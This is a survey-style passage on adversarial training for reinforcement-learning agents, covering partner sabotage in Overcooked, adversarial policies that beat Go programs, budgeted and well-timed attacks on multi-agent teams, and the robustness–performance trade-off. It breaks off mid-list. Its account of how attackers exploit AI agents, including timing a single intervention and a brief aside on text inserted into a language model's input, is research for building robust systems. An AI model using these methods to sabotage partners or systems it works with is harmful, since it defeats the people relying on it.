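# Training agents against a constrained sabotaging partner, and how far the robustness carries over to people

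## Agents, partners and adversaries

Training against an adversarial partner is a technique from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The program intended for use, the agent, practises a task with a second program, the adversary, which is trained to make the agent do badly. Researchers hope that an agent whose weaknesses have been exposed in training will cope better with partners it hasn't trained with, especially people. They took the idea from purely competitive games such as chess and Go. It suits cooperative tasks much less well, because an unrestricted partner can simply wreck the task, so much of the work in this area is about how to limit the adversary.

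### Two cooks in a kitchen

Much of this research uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built it to test coordination and described it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks, each controlled by a person or by software, share a small grid kitchen, where dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. The cooks put three onions into a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each delivery gives both cooks the same 20-point reward. At each timestep, a cook can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The score is the total reward over an episode of 400 timesteps.

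Carroll and colleagues drew five layouts, which have since become standard:

- *Cramped Room* is a single tight space in which the cooks easily collide.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* gives each cook a position better suited to some jobs than to others.
- *Coordination Ring* makes both cooks travel between opposite corners, so they have to agree on a direction.
- *Forced Coordination* splits the kitchen so that neither cook can serve a soup alone.
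- *Counter Circuit* rewards a trick that is not obvious, passing onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it.

Two cooks cannot occupy the same location, so one can ruin a game by blocking the other. The same rule appears in the instructions for human players in *CooT* (2025). Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, tested two training methods that reward agents for scoring high with their own copies and low with other agents. In *Cramped Room*, the resulting agents scored 240 and 220 points with their own copies, and 1.25 and 2 points with the others. If a soup is worth 20 points there, as in the original, 240 points is twelve soups an episode and 1.25 points is one soup in sixteen episodes. In the recordings, a cook whose partner was not its own copy would stand in front of the plate dispenser and stay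 there. The partner could fill pots but, without a plate, could not deliver any soup.

Both cooks in that experiment were software. A person with a keyboard could do the same thing just as easily.

### Returns, copies and strangers

The formal model of the kitchen is a two-player Markov game. It has a set of states (where the cooks stand, what they carry, what is in the pots) and a set of actions for each player. One rule sets the reward for each combination of state and actions. Another sets the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and the two players' actions. A player's policy gives the probability of each action in every state. Some games hide part of the state, so a policy has to rely on the history of what the player has seen and done. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for example, players see everyone's cards except their own.

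The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. V(agent, partner) is the agent's return when those two policies play together, averaged over chance events and random choices. The partner's average return is also V(agent, partner) in Overcooked, but it is −V(agent, partner) in a zero-sum game such as Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

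A best response to a partner is any policy that maximizes V(agent, partner) for that partner. Self-play is training or testing an agent with a copy of itself, and the self-play score is V(agent, agent). Cross-play pairs the agent with a policy from a separate training run. The two seats in a game may involve different jobs, so the cross-play score averages over both seat assignments.

An agent's score with its own copy can be very different from its score with a stranger. A ten-lever game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows this clearly. Two players each pull a lever without consulting, and they earn 1 point if they pull the same one and nothing otherwise. An agent trained in self-play settles on some lever and scores a perfect 1 with its copy. But the levers are interchangeable, so agents from two separate training runs match only about one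 time in ten. If one lever is worth only 0.9, self-play agents still avoid it because the others are worth more, and separately trained agents match about one time in nine. Two strangers who both reason that the odd lever is the only one they can agree on earn 0.9 every time, which is slightly less than an agent earns with its copy but far more than separately trained self-play agents average together.

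Hu and colleagues called the aim of playing well with a new partner, without practicing together first, zero-shot coordination. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) uses the term narrowly, for new partners that come from the same training algorithm, and calls work with partners of any origin "ad hoc teamplay". *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses it broadly, for any partner not met in training, including people. The broad sense is the relevant one for adversarial partners, because members of the public don't come from a training algorithm.

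The usual test of how much agents depend on private conventions uses a single implementation of an algorithm. Researchers run it several times from different random starting points, then compare the average score of agents paired with themselves (self-play) with that of agents paired across runs (cross-play). In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked whether this makes the algorithm look better than it is by varying the code as well as the starting points. They trained 176 policies from 22 implementations of Hu and colleagues' method and kept the 11 implementations whose agents played competently with themselves. Pairs from the same implementation scored 4.89 on average and pairs from different ones scored 4.85, which is no meaningful difference. This supports testing with a single implementation, at least for one algorithm in one game. It is not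 evidence of how well the agents would play with people, since people are not produced by any implementation.

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often substitute a human proxy, a model that imitates recorded human play. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games per kitchen layout, each played by a pair of people, and trained models to predict each player's next action from the state of the game. They trained a separate model on each half of the recordings, so that an agent could practise with one and be tested with the other. The models sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, and a hand-written rule then made them act at random.

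Dizdarević and colleagues had far more data for their Hanabi proxies, including 101,096 two-player games, but they did not rely on imitation alone either, because it works poorly in situations absent from the recordings. They trained the imitating model further in self-play, with a penalty for drifting from human choices. The resulting proxy plays better than one trained only by imitation and still resembles the people in the data. But a proxy remains a simplification. Carroll and colleagues noticed that real players learned within an episode to keep out of the agent's way, which their proxy could not do.

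### Why competition supplies its own adversary

Carroll and colleagues use a two-move game to show why a method that works in chess can fail in a cooperative cooking game. The agent goes left or right, and then the other player does. Going left leads to a payoff of 1 or 8, and going right leads to 3 or 7.

Suppose the game is zero-sum, so the other player tries to keep the agent's payoff low. The agent expects 1 from going left and 3 from going right, so it goes right. If the other player blunders, the agent gets 7, so wrongly assuming a competent opponent has done it no harm. Now suppose that both players receive the payoff. An agent that assumes a competent partner goes left for the 8, but if the partner blunders, both get 1, the worst result in the game. Unlike an opponent's mistake, which helps the agent, a partner's mistake hurts both players, and it hurts most when the agent never prepared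 for it.

Self-play training has the same asymmetry. In a zero-sum game, the agent plays against a copy of itself, which scores more whenever it does something the agent handles badly. Training therefore steers the copy towards the agent's weaknesses, the agent loses, and further training repairs them, so nobody has to design an adversary. In a cooperative game, as Lauffer and colleagues point out, the incentive is reversed. If the agent cannot cope with a cook who walks anticlockwise, walking anticlockwise lowers the copy's score too, so training steers the copy away from it. The weakness remains, and the self-play score does not reveal it, which is one reason such agents tend to do worse with people than with copies of themselves.

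Self-play can miss weaknesses even in competitive games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, and the adversary won more than 97% of games. It won by luring KataGo into blunders that self-play had never corrected, not by playing Go well.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried three defences: training on positions from the attack, nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a different neural network design. None held against newly trained adversaries. One adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's training computation, won 81% of games against the defender from the nine-round method, though it did less well when the defender searched further ahead. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself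 is the cause, since an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may never lead the game into the unusual positions where the weakness lies. So zero-sum self-play mainly attacks weaknesses that a copy of the agent is likely to find.

The natural response, in either sort of game, is to train an adversary on purpose. The standard objective is worst-case training, also called maximin, which selects the agent whose lowest V(agent, adversary) across all possible adversaries is highest. In practice the agent and adversary learn together, with the adversary updated to lower V(agent, adversary) and the agent updated to raise it.

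Under this objective, an adversary in Go is only trying to win, and can do so only by legal moves. In a cooperative game, the adversary has to destroy a reward that it shares. In *Forced Coordination*, where neither cook can serve alone, an adversary that stands still holds the score at zero whatever the agent does. The smallest value of V(agent, adversary) is then zero for every agent, so the objective ranks the best possible cook no higher than the worst. Chaudhary and colleagues call the objective "fundamentally misaligned" with cooperation for this sort of reason.

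When the objective distinguishes between agents, it favours cautious ones. In the two-move game with shared payoffs, the worst-case choice is to go right, which guarantees 3, while going left guarantees only 1. With a competent partner, the cautious agent earns 7 when it could have earned 8. The difference is small only because of the payoffs in this example. If the left branch had offered 80 instead of 8, the worst-case choice would still have been to go right.

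### Three people who might be holding the other controller

How cautious an agent should be depends on who its partner is. At least three kinds of people can make an agent fail, and they call for different remedies.

**The competent stranger** plays well but has different habits from the agent's. In *Coordination Ring*, agents trained in self-play usually expected players to move in only one direction. People had no such preference, and the two kept colliding until the person gave way. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, and a player who prefers to cook with tomatoes. The agent, which had trained only with other programs, ignored this preference and added onions, producing a mixed soup that matched no order. The person's plan was sound, and the agent needed to recognise it and go along with it.

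**The fallible helper** wants what the agent wants but makes mistakes. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a cook who should add an onion to a half-full pot, because the agent is better placed to deliver the finished soup, but who goes to fetch a plate instead. An agent that assumes perfect play keeps heading for the plates too, and the pot stays half full. The same study found that people move much more slowly than a planning program assumed. It helps if the agent watches what its partner actually does and covers for any lapses.

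**The attacker** wants the agent to fail. The Go result is an example, because human experts learned the adversary's strategy and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help. In a kitchen, the attacker might be the cook at the plate dispenser. This person is no longer pursuing the shared score. Going along with a partner's plan is the right response to the competent stranger, but the attacker may be relying on the agent to do that.

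Helpful, confused and hostile partners can look alike to an agent for a while. A cook who has stood beside the plates for ten timesteps may be waiting for a soup to finish, may have lost track of the game, or may be blocking the way. An agent trained only against blockers could reasonably treat all three as blockers, and so be no help to a cook who is waiting or confused.

The score also doesn't separate adversaries that an agent can learn to handle from those it can't. Lauffer and colleagues found an adversary that cut a self-play agent's score in *Cramped Room* from 240 points to 4.6 without deliberately going near the plates. It walked anticlockwise while the agent was used to clockwise movement, so each cook waited for the other to move aside. By V(agent, adversary), this is almost as damaging as the blockade. An agent can learn to step aside, but training can't help it get a plate from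 a blocked dispenser.

A designer who wants the first kind of lesson without the second has to restrict the adversary to a set of allowed behaviours, called the constraint set, and take the worst case only within that set. If the set is too small, the agent meets only behaviour it can already handle. If it is too large, the adversary goes back to the plate dispenser.

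## Limiting how often and how strongly an adversary can act

The simplest way to stop an adversary from wrecking a task is to ration its interference. A budget caps how strongly, how often or how many times the adversary may interfere, and the constraint set contains everything that fits under the cap. Papers use the word "budget" for several different caps:

| Budget | What the adversary may do | What decides the moment |
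| --- | --- | --- |
| Force cap | Act at every timestep, with an action no larger than a fixed size | Nothing: the adversary acts all the time |
| Takeover probability α | Replace the intended action with probability α at each timestep | Chance |
| Intervention cap K | Replace the intended action at up to K timesteps per episode | The adversary |
| Divergence bound | Follow any policy within a fixed distance of a reference policy | The adversary, if the bound applies only on average |

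A reference policy is a fixed policy for normal behaviour, such as that of a competent cook. Total variation is a common measure of how far another policy is from it. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities the two policies give each action, so it is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies with no action in common.

In a kitchen episode of 400 timesteps, a takeover probability of 0.1 and a cap of 40 interventions both allow about 40 bad actions, but their effects are quite different. With random takeovers, the normal cook regains control at the next timestep nine times out of ten, so a blockade of the plate dispenser soon ends. An adversary with 40 interventions can use them in a row and block the dispenser for a tenth of the episode. A force cap means little in this game because a cook's moves don't vary in strength.

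### Forces on a simulated robot

The force cap comes from robotics. A controller that learned to walk in a simulator may fall over on a real floor that is more slippery than the simulated one. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, treated such mismatches as extra forces on the robot and trained an adversary to choose them. They used five simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a one-legged robot hop. The adversary could push only at points the researchers had picked, such as the centre of the pole or the hopper's foot, and only up to a set strength.

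Training alternates between the two policies:

1. Both policies start out random.
2. The adversary's policy stays fixed while the agent practises against it for a set number of rounds and learns to raise its return.
3. The agent's policy stays fixed while the adversary learns. Its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the policies settle.

The adversary has to keep learning because an agent that faced one fixed adversary could memorize its pushes. The adversary also chose its pushes well. For example, when the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the agent could have steadied the pole by slowing down.

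Pinto and colleagues also claimed that a stronger adversary makes training optimize lower percentiles of the return. Suppose a controller earns 100 points in nine worlds out of ten and 20 points in the tenth. Its mean return is 92, but its mean over the worst tenth of worlds is 20. Ordinary training raises the first number, while some robust control methods raise the second, called conditional value at risk. An adversary steers episodes towards bad outcomes, so training against it should also improve the worst returns. The method reduces to ordinary training when the adversary can apply no force. Very large forces make learning unstable, and in the extreme the adversary can always prevent success.

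This intuition is useful, but Pinto and colleagues did not derive which force corresponds to which percentile. An adversary that fully optimizes within its cap also finds the single worst allowed disturbance, rather than averaging over the worst tenth of cases. So the designer has to find a suitable force by trial and error.

Still, the training carried over to conditions the adversary had never produced. The adversary could only push, but agents trained against it coped better than ordinary ones when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction of the floor. That is good evidence for treating physical mismatches as forces, but there is no obvious force that could represent a partner's strange habits.

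### Replacing an action or bending it

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) let the adversary interfere with the agent's actions instead of the robot's body. They defined two versions of a Markov decision process, the one-player counterpart of the Markov game. In both, a number α between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's power, with 0 giving it none.

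In the probabilistic version, the adversary takes over with probability α. If π(a | s) is the agent's probability of choosing action *a* in state *s*, and π̄(a | s) is the adversary's, the policy that actually runs is

π_mix(a | s) = (1 − α) π(a | s) + α π̄(a | s).

In the noisy version, both choose an action at every timestep, and the robot carries out a weighted average of the two:

executed action = (1 − α) a + α ā,

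where *a* comes from the agent and *ā* from the adversary. Both versions use the worst-case objective.

Suppose an agent steers a car 10 degrees left while the adversary steers 30 degrees right, with α = 0.1. In the probabilistic version, the car turns 10 degrees left nine times out of ten and 30 degrees right the other time. In the noisy version, it turns 6 degrees left every time. Tessler and colleagues compare the first to someone suddenly shoving a robot and the second to a constant force, such as the robot being heavier than expected. The noisy version needs actions that can be averaged, so it would not work in the kitchen, where there is nothing halfway between moving left and picking up an onion.

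The two versions also differ in whether the agent can benefit from acting randomly. In the probabilistic version, there is always a best policy that picks one definite action in each state. Only one side's action counts at any timestep, so the agent gains nothing by being unpredictable. In the noisy version, the two actions combine, and the adversary can tailor its own to a predictable agent. For example, suppose actions range from −1 to 1, α is 0.5, and the reward is the square of the executed action. If the agent picks a definite action, the adversary can pick its negative and make the reward zero. If the agent chooses between −1 and 1 with equal probability, its expected reward is (1 + ā²)/4, where ā is the adversary's action, so it gets at least a quarter on average whatever the adversary does.

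To choose α, Tessler and colleagues trained hopping robots with five values from 0.01 to 0.2 and tested them with body masses not used in training. The probabilistic version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, while the noisy version showed no clear pattern. They then used 0.1 for other tasks. Both versions beat ordinary training in most of them, but in pole balancing, agents from the probabilistic version did worse than ordinarily trained ones. One possible reason is that the settings were chosen on the hopping task. Another is that an adversary with that much control can keep the agent from balancing the pole, in which case an α that helps in one task can be too high for another.

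A takeover probability also implies a divergence bound. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) describes the possible mixed policies as a set centred on the agent's policy and notes the close relation to sets based on total variation. In the formula above, the difference between π_mix and π is α times the difference between π̄ and π, so the total variation distance between π_mix and π is at most α. But a policy within distance α of π can't always be produced by a takeover with probability α. If the agent goes left or right with equal probability, a distance of 0.1 allows a policy that goes left 40% of the time, but a takeover probability of 0.1 leaves at least nine tenths of the original 50%, so the mixed policy must go left at least 45% of the time.

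### From disturbances to teammates

In these decision processes, the agent's own actions go wrong. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) applies almost the same formula to cooperative games, where the disruption has to come from another player. At each timestep, the partner follows its normal policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial policy with probability ε. The partner is an ordinary teammate at ε = 0 and an unrestricted adversary at ε = 1.

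In a cruder test from *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), there is a 30% chance at each timestep that one randomly chosen teammate has to take a random legal action. In a team of five, each member then acts at random about 6% of the time. The test has a takeover probability but no adversary, because nobody chooses the actions to cause harm.

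A designer who trains with one fixed ε has to guess how hostile the partner will be. Kazari and Dán (2026) tried to avoid this guess in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*. Their method, BATPAL, trains a team whose members don't know whether one of them is an adversary, which one it is, or what its goal is.

The game begins by randomly assigning each team member a type. Type 0 wants the team to score well. Every other type has a different aim, such as minimizing the team's score. Types stay fixed for the episode, and players can't see each other's types. A solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player's policy is the best available given their beliefs, and players update those beliefs from their observations using Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

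There are infinitely many possible aims, so Kazari and Dán sort adversaries by the damage they do to a reference team, one that has learned to cooperate without any adversary. Let V_max be the reference team's normal return. Let V_min be the lowest return that an adversary can force by replacing one member while the others carry on as before. If the team earns V_ref with a particular adversary, the severity of that adversary is

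η = (V_max − V_ref) / (V_max − V_min).

A harmless member has severity 0 and the worst possible member has severity 1. The experiments divide this range into four equal levels. If V_max is 100 and V_min is 0, a level-2 adversary must leave the reference team with at least 50 points but fewer than 75. The limit therefore applies to lost return, not to the number of bad actions or the distance between policies.

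Each adversary is trained to lower the score of the team now in training as much as possible, but its effect on the reference team's score must stay within the range set by its level. For a level-2 adversary, that range is a loss of 25 to 50 points. Each training update for an adversary uses games with both teams. A penalty grows steeply as the adversary nears either end of its range, and if it goes outside, the update only pushes it back.

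The team learns at the same time. Each member has a network that takes in what the member has observed so far and estimates who the adversary is and how severe it is. During training, these estimates can be checked against the true types. The member's policy takes the estimate as an input, so the member can cooperate normally with a sound team and change its behaviour as an adversary seems more likely.

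Kazari and Dán also proved that adversaries with very different severities must behave differently. With rewards between −1 and 1 and fully visible states, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between two adversaries' policies (another measure of distance between probability distributions) is at least

(1 − γ)² / 2 × (difference in V_ref)²,

where γ is the discount factor. The guarantee is rather weak in long tasks. With γ = 0.99, a difference of 50 points, a quarter of the largest possible, guarantees a divergence of only 0.125. It also works in one direction only: two adversaries with the same severity may behave nothing like each other.

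The tests included small combat scenarios in the video game StarCraft II. In one scenario with five teammates, an ordinarily trained team lost every game against an adversary trained to minimize the team's reward. The BATPAL team, which had not met this adversary in training either, won 72% of games, and a team trained for this adversary won 75%. BATPAL did less well against another new adversary, which balanced doing damage against looking normal. It won 52% of those games, while a team trained for that adversary won 83%. Without any adversary, BATPAL won 98%, so the protection did little harm to its normal play in this scenario. BATPAL was not always the best of the general methods. Against its own mildest adversary in the same scenario, it won 66% of games, while the method from *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* won 84%.

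Several of the test adversaries had learned to beat rival methods, so an adversary trained from scratch against the finished team might do more harm, as happened with the defended Go programs.

Knowing the severity of an adversary's attacks may not be enough to defend against them. Kazari and Dán trained a version of the team that received the adversary's true type instead of an estimate. Against the reward-minimizing adversary in the five-member combat scenario, this version won only 34% of games, about as many as a team with no information about types. Kazari and Dán attribute this to the type giving the severity of an attack but not its form. In a simpler movement task, receiving the true type helped against one new adversary and hurt against two others.

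### A penalty in place of a cap

All these limits are hard cutoffs that rule out any adversary even slightly beyond them. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2024) replaces the cutoff with a penalty. Its adversary tampers with the agent's observations, not with anyone's actions, but the same idea could apply to a partner.

The usual hard limit lets the adversary shift an observation by any amount up to a fixed distance. Nakanishi and colleagues instead start from a prior, a probability distribution over the errors that one would expect in practice, such as ordinary sensor noise. The adversary minimizes

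expected return + β × (divergence from the prior),

where β sets the price of unusual behaviour. If the divergence is of the Kullback–Leibler kind, the best solution has a simple form. The adversary's probability of showing the agent a false observation is proportional to

prior probability × exp(−Q/β),

where Q is the return that the agent can expect after acting on that observation. The adversary thus picks an error more often than the prior would if it is damaging, and less often if it is harmless. With a very large β, it behaves like ordinary noise. As β falls towards zero, it concentrates on the worst error that the prior allows.

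Suppose there are two possible errors. A harmless one has a prior probability of 99% and leaves the agent with a return of 10. A disastrous one has a prior probability of 1% and leaves the agent with a return of 0. The adversary picks the disastrous error about 2.7% of the time with β = 10, 60% with β = 2, and 99.6% with β = 1.

A soft limit therefore allows rare behaviour when the damage is large enough to outweigh the penalty. If the harmless error leaves a return of 100 instead of 10, the adversary with β = 10 also picks the disaster 99.6% of the time. The penalty has to match the scale of the rewards, since one that restrains the adversary when little is at stake may not do so when the stakes are higher. Only errors with a prior probability of zero are ruled out completely.

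In practice, Nakanishi and colleagues drew 64 noisy observations at a time and let the adversary choose among them with these weights. They trained simulated robots with β = 4 and tested them against both weaker and stronger adversaries. When β was 4 or more, the robots did at least as well as those trained with an existing robust method. When β was between 0 and 1, a stronger attack than they had trained against, they did worse than the existing method in the hopping task. Training with a soft limit therefore still prepares the agent for a particular strength of adversary.

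### One intervention at the right moment

Now take two adversaries with the same budget and let them differ only in timing. An episode has 400 timesteps, and the task succeeds unless something goes wrong at one of them, say when a cook adds the last ingredient to the only pot. Each adversary may interfere once. One does so at a random timestep and ruins the task one time in 400. The other waits for the critical timestep and ruins it every time. The cap is the same, and the agent's success rate is 99.75% with one adversary and zero with the other. (An attacker who may insert only one piece of text into a language model's input has a budget of one in the same sense.)

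A takeover probability of 1/400 also allows one intervention per episode on average, but the adversary can't save it for the critical timestep. It has only a 1/400 chance of being in control then, so the task still succeeds at least 99.75% of the time. A divergence bound that limits the total variation distance to 1/400 in every state gives similar protection, because the adversary can raise the chance of a critical mistake by at most 1/400. If the bound applies only to the average over the episode, the adversary can behave perfectly for 399 timesteps and do whatever it likes at the remaining one.

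In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of timing in StarCraft combat. They adopted a cap from Yuan and colleagues (2023) that lets the adversary change the team's actions in at most K timesteps. Their adversary first disrupts one randomly chosen team member. For the next few timesteps, it disrupts the members that would otherwise adjust most to help it.

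The adversary times its attacks using a model that predicts how the battle will unfold and how far the team's expected return would drop if an attack began at each of the next 20 timesteps. The adversary is more likely to strike when the predicted drop is large. Lee and colleagues compared it with an adversary that made the same number of attacks but started them at random. In both scenarios they tried, the well-timed attacks did more harm to an ordinary team. Teams trained against well-timed attacks were also more robust, but the test used well-timed attacks too, which gave them an advantage.

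Across six scenarios in the study, an ordinary team won 98.7% of games without attacks, 78.6% under random attacks and 39.4% under the full method. The difference between the two attacks can't be attributed to timing alone, because the random attacks also used random targets and random actions. The budget also counts attacked timesteps rather than changed actions. In a scenario with eight soldiers, the full method could change one soldier's action at the first timestep and three soldiers' actions at each of the next three, for a total of ten changed actions on a budget of four timesteps.

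Lee and colleagues got the best training results when the adversary favoured the moments with the largest predicted drop but did not always choose them. When it attacked almost only at those moments, the team became less robust, apparently because it had encountered too little variety in training. Nearly uniform timing also gave worse results.

Better timing rules don't fix a more basic problem: a budget limits the amount of interference but not the kind. Lauffer and colleagues, for example, had two kitchen adversaries, a cook who blocked the plate dispenser and one who walked anticlockwise. If 240 points is the normal score and zero the lowest possible, their severities on Kazari and Dán's scale are about 0.99 and 0.98, which puts both in the top level. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from games with different agents. An adversary confined to that level would choose whichever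 behaviour hurts the current agent more, which is the blockade once the agent has learned to step aside for the walker. A tighter cap would weaken the blockade, but also the walker, which is the one worth training against.

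## What a stronger adversary costs the trained agent

A designer who wants the agent to practise with the anticlockwise walker could keep a generous budget, but the agent would then face the blockade in training too. It might learn to rely on nobody, and so do worse with partners who would have helped.

### A joint plan and a solo plan

Suppose the agent chooses once between two plans. The joint plan earns a reward of 10 if the partner helps and 0 if the partner sabotages it. The solo plan earns 4 whatever the partner does. In *Counter Circuit*, the joint plan might be to pass onions across the counter, and the solo plan to carry them around it.

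In training, the partner normally helps, but with probability α an adversary takes over and sabotages the joint plan. The joint plan is then worth 10(1 − α) on average, more than the solo plan's 4 as long as α is below 0.6. Above 0.6, an agent trained for the worst case chooses the solo plan.

Now pair the trained agent with a person who means to help but ruins the joint plan by mistake 10% of the time:

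| Takeover probability in training | Return the agent can guarantee | Plan it learns | Return with this person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | Joint | 9 |
| 0.3 | 7 | Joint | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | Joint | 9 |
| 0.7 | 4 | Solo | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | Solo | 4 |

The agent trained at α = 0.7 earns 4 where the joint plan would have earned 9. If a designer raises α in small steps, the agent's plan doesn't change until α passes 0.6, and then its return with this person drops by more than half at once.

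Preparing for too little sabotage also reduces what the agent earns, but here often by less than preparing for too much. An agent that learned the joint plan earns 3 with a partner who sabotages 70% of the time and 0 with one who always sabotages, while the solo plan would earn 4 in either case. If some partners always sabotage and the rest err 10% of the time, the solo plan earns more on average only when more than five in nine partners are saboteurs.

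An agent's guaranteed return is its lowest V(agent, adversary) over the constraint set. Enlarging the set can lower this minimum but can't raise it, so the best guarantee available to any agent can't rise either. Any decline in the guarantee only reflects the worse partners in the larger set. The loss caused by training is the drop in nominal performance, the agent's return when nobody interferes, which falls from 10 to 4 in this game.

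Enlarging the set of partners doesn't always lower nominal performance, though. Suppose plan A earns 4 with a helpful partner, 4 with an idle one and 0 with one who blocks the way, while plan B earns 9, 3 and 3. If the set contains only helpful and idle partners, worst-case training selects A, which guarantees 4. Adding the blocker lowers A's worst case to 0, so training selects B instead, and the return with a helpful partner rises from 4 to 9.

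An agent that can watch its partner over several rounds also has better options than sticking to one choice. Suppose the joint-or-solo game runs for ten rounds with a partner who either always helps or always sabotages. An agent that tries the joint plan once, and switches to working alone if it fails, scores 100 with the helper and 36 with the saboteur. An agent that always works alone scores 40 with either. Worst-case training still favors always working alone, because it selects the strategy with the higher minimum score, regardless of how well the other strategy does with the helper.

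### Measured losses

Experiments on simulated robots show how much a stronger adversary can lower the trained agent's performance. The adversary alters the robot's motor commands or observations, so these experiments are evidence about adversarial training in general, not about partners in a shared task.

In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues trained robots to drive to a goal, then trained an adversary to alter the robots' motor commands and steer them to a different goal. Each time a robot reached either goal, a new pair appeared. Under attack, the robots reached their own goal 0.96 times per episode and the adversary's 10.82 times. After further training against the adversary, they reached their own goal 5.72 times and the adversary's 6.04 times. But the further training also reduced the number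 of goals they reached without an attack, from 11.5 per episode to 9.44.

The retrained robots thus reached 4.76 more of their own goals per attacked episode and 2.06 fewer per ordinary one. The training therefore raises the average number of goals reached only if attacks occur in more than about 30% of episodes. This calculation ignores any extra harm from ending up at the adversary's goal. The robots that became robust also gave more full-power commands in one direction or the other, which Lee and colleagues warn can wear out real machinery.

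Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) found much larger losses in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. They compared ordinary training with worst-case training on four walking and running robots, using an adversary that makes small changes to what the robot observes. The last column below shows the same break-even calculation for the most damaging attack they tried against each robot.

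| Task | Return without attack, ordinary → worst-case training | Return under the worst attack, ordinary → worst-case training | Share of attacked episodes at which the two break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3,081 → 2,101 | 79 → 1,001 | 52% |
| Walker2d | 4,662 → 2,095 | 336 → 1,270 | 73% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 → 1,412 | −213 → 1,079 | 74% |
| Ant | 5,381 → 1,709 | −3,107 → 1,648 | 44% |

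In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, worst-case training reduced the nominal return by 72%. The robust agent would be the better choice on average only if someone attacked it in three out of four episodes. The average isn't always the right measure, since one fall may break an expensive robot, but few robots are likely to face attacks that often.

In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) found much smaller losses on the same four tasks with the same limits on changes to observations. They used a soft limit on the adversary, like the one in their earlier work, and derived its attacks from the agent's own estimates of future return instead of training a separate attacker. One version of their method changed the nominal return from 3,199 to 3,228 in Hopper, from 5,866 to 5,604 in Walker2d and from 6,583 to 6,719 in Ant. The only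 big drop was in HalfCheetah, from 10,985 to 5,881.

### Is the loss unavoidable?

Even an agent that solves the worst-case problem exactly may have a lower nominal return than the best ordinary agent, and better training cannot remove this inherent loss. In the joint-or-solo game with α = 0.7, the inherent loss is 6. Any further loss comes from training that failed to find the exact solution.

Nakanishi and colleagues give an example of an inherent trade-off. An agent has to cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. The narrow bridge is quicker when the agent can see clearly, but the wide one is safer in fog. An agent that must commit to one bridge and prepares for fog will use the wide one on clear days too.

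An inherent cost can't explain the Walker2d results, because it depends on the task and the constraint set, and both were nearly the same in the two studies. Li and colleagues' agent scored 2,095 without attack and 1,270 under the worst attack, while Nakanishi and colleagues' agent scored 5,604 and 4,981. The attackers and learning algorithms differed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too wide for the weaker agent to be the best that worst-case training can produce.

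The results for HalfCheetah are less clear. In the comparison by Nakanishi and colleagues, no robust agent scored above 7,487 without attack, while the ordinary agent scored 10,985. The fastest way of running may be fragile, or researchers may not yet have found a way that is both fast and robust.

Li and colleagues give a theoretical reason to attribute the lost performance to training. They consider an adversary that may change an observation only in ways that leave the best action the same. An agent that always takes the best action can ignore these changes, so the same policy is best with and without the adversary, and robustness need not lower the return. Training misses this policy because it improves the agent in small steps and can stop where no small step raises the return, even if a much better policy exists. Li and colleagues argue that a very strong adversary creates more of these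 stopping points. They therefore adjust the adversary's strength during training, and report that this consistently beats training at full strength.

Their theory doesn't extend to the joint-or-solo game, because sabotage changes which plan is best. Many bad partners in a kitchen also change the best plan. The right response to a partner who really is blocking the plate dispenser differs from the right response to one who is fetching a plate. So partners can cause an inherent loss in performance even where small errors in a robot's sensors don't.

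### Averaging over several adversaries

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce both kinds of loss by using a group of adversaries, which they call a herd. They worried that agents would prepare for conditions that never occur. For example, if an adversary can change a helicopter's physical properties to impossible values, the controller has to give up performance in real conditions to do better in impossible ones.

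Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The agent plays against every adversary in the herd, which gives an estimate of its return with each.
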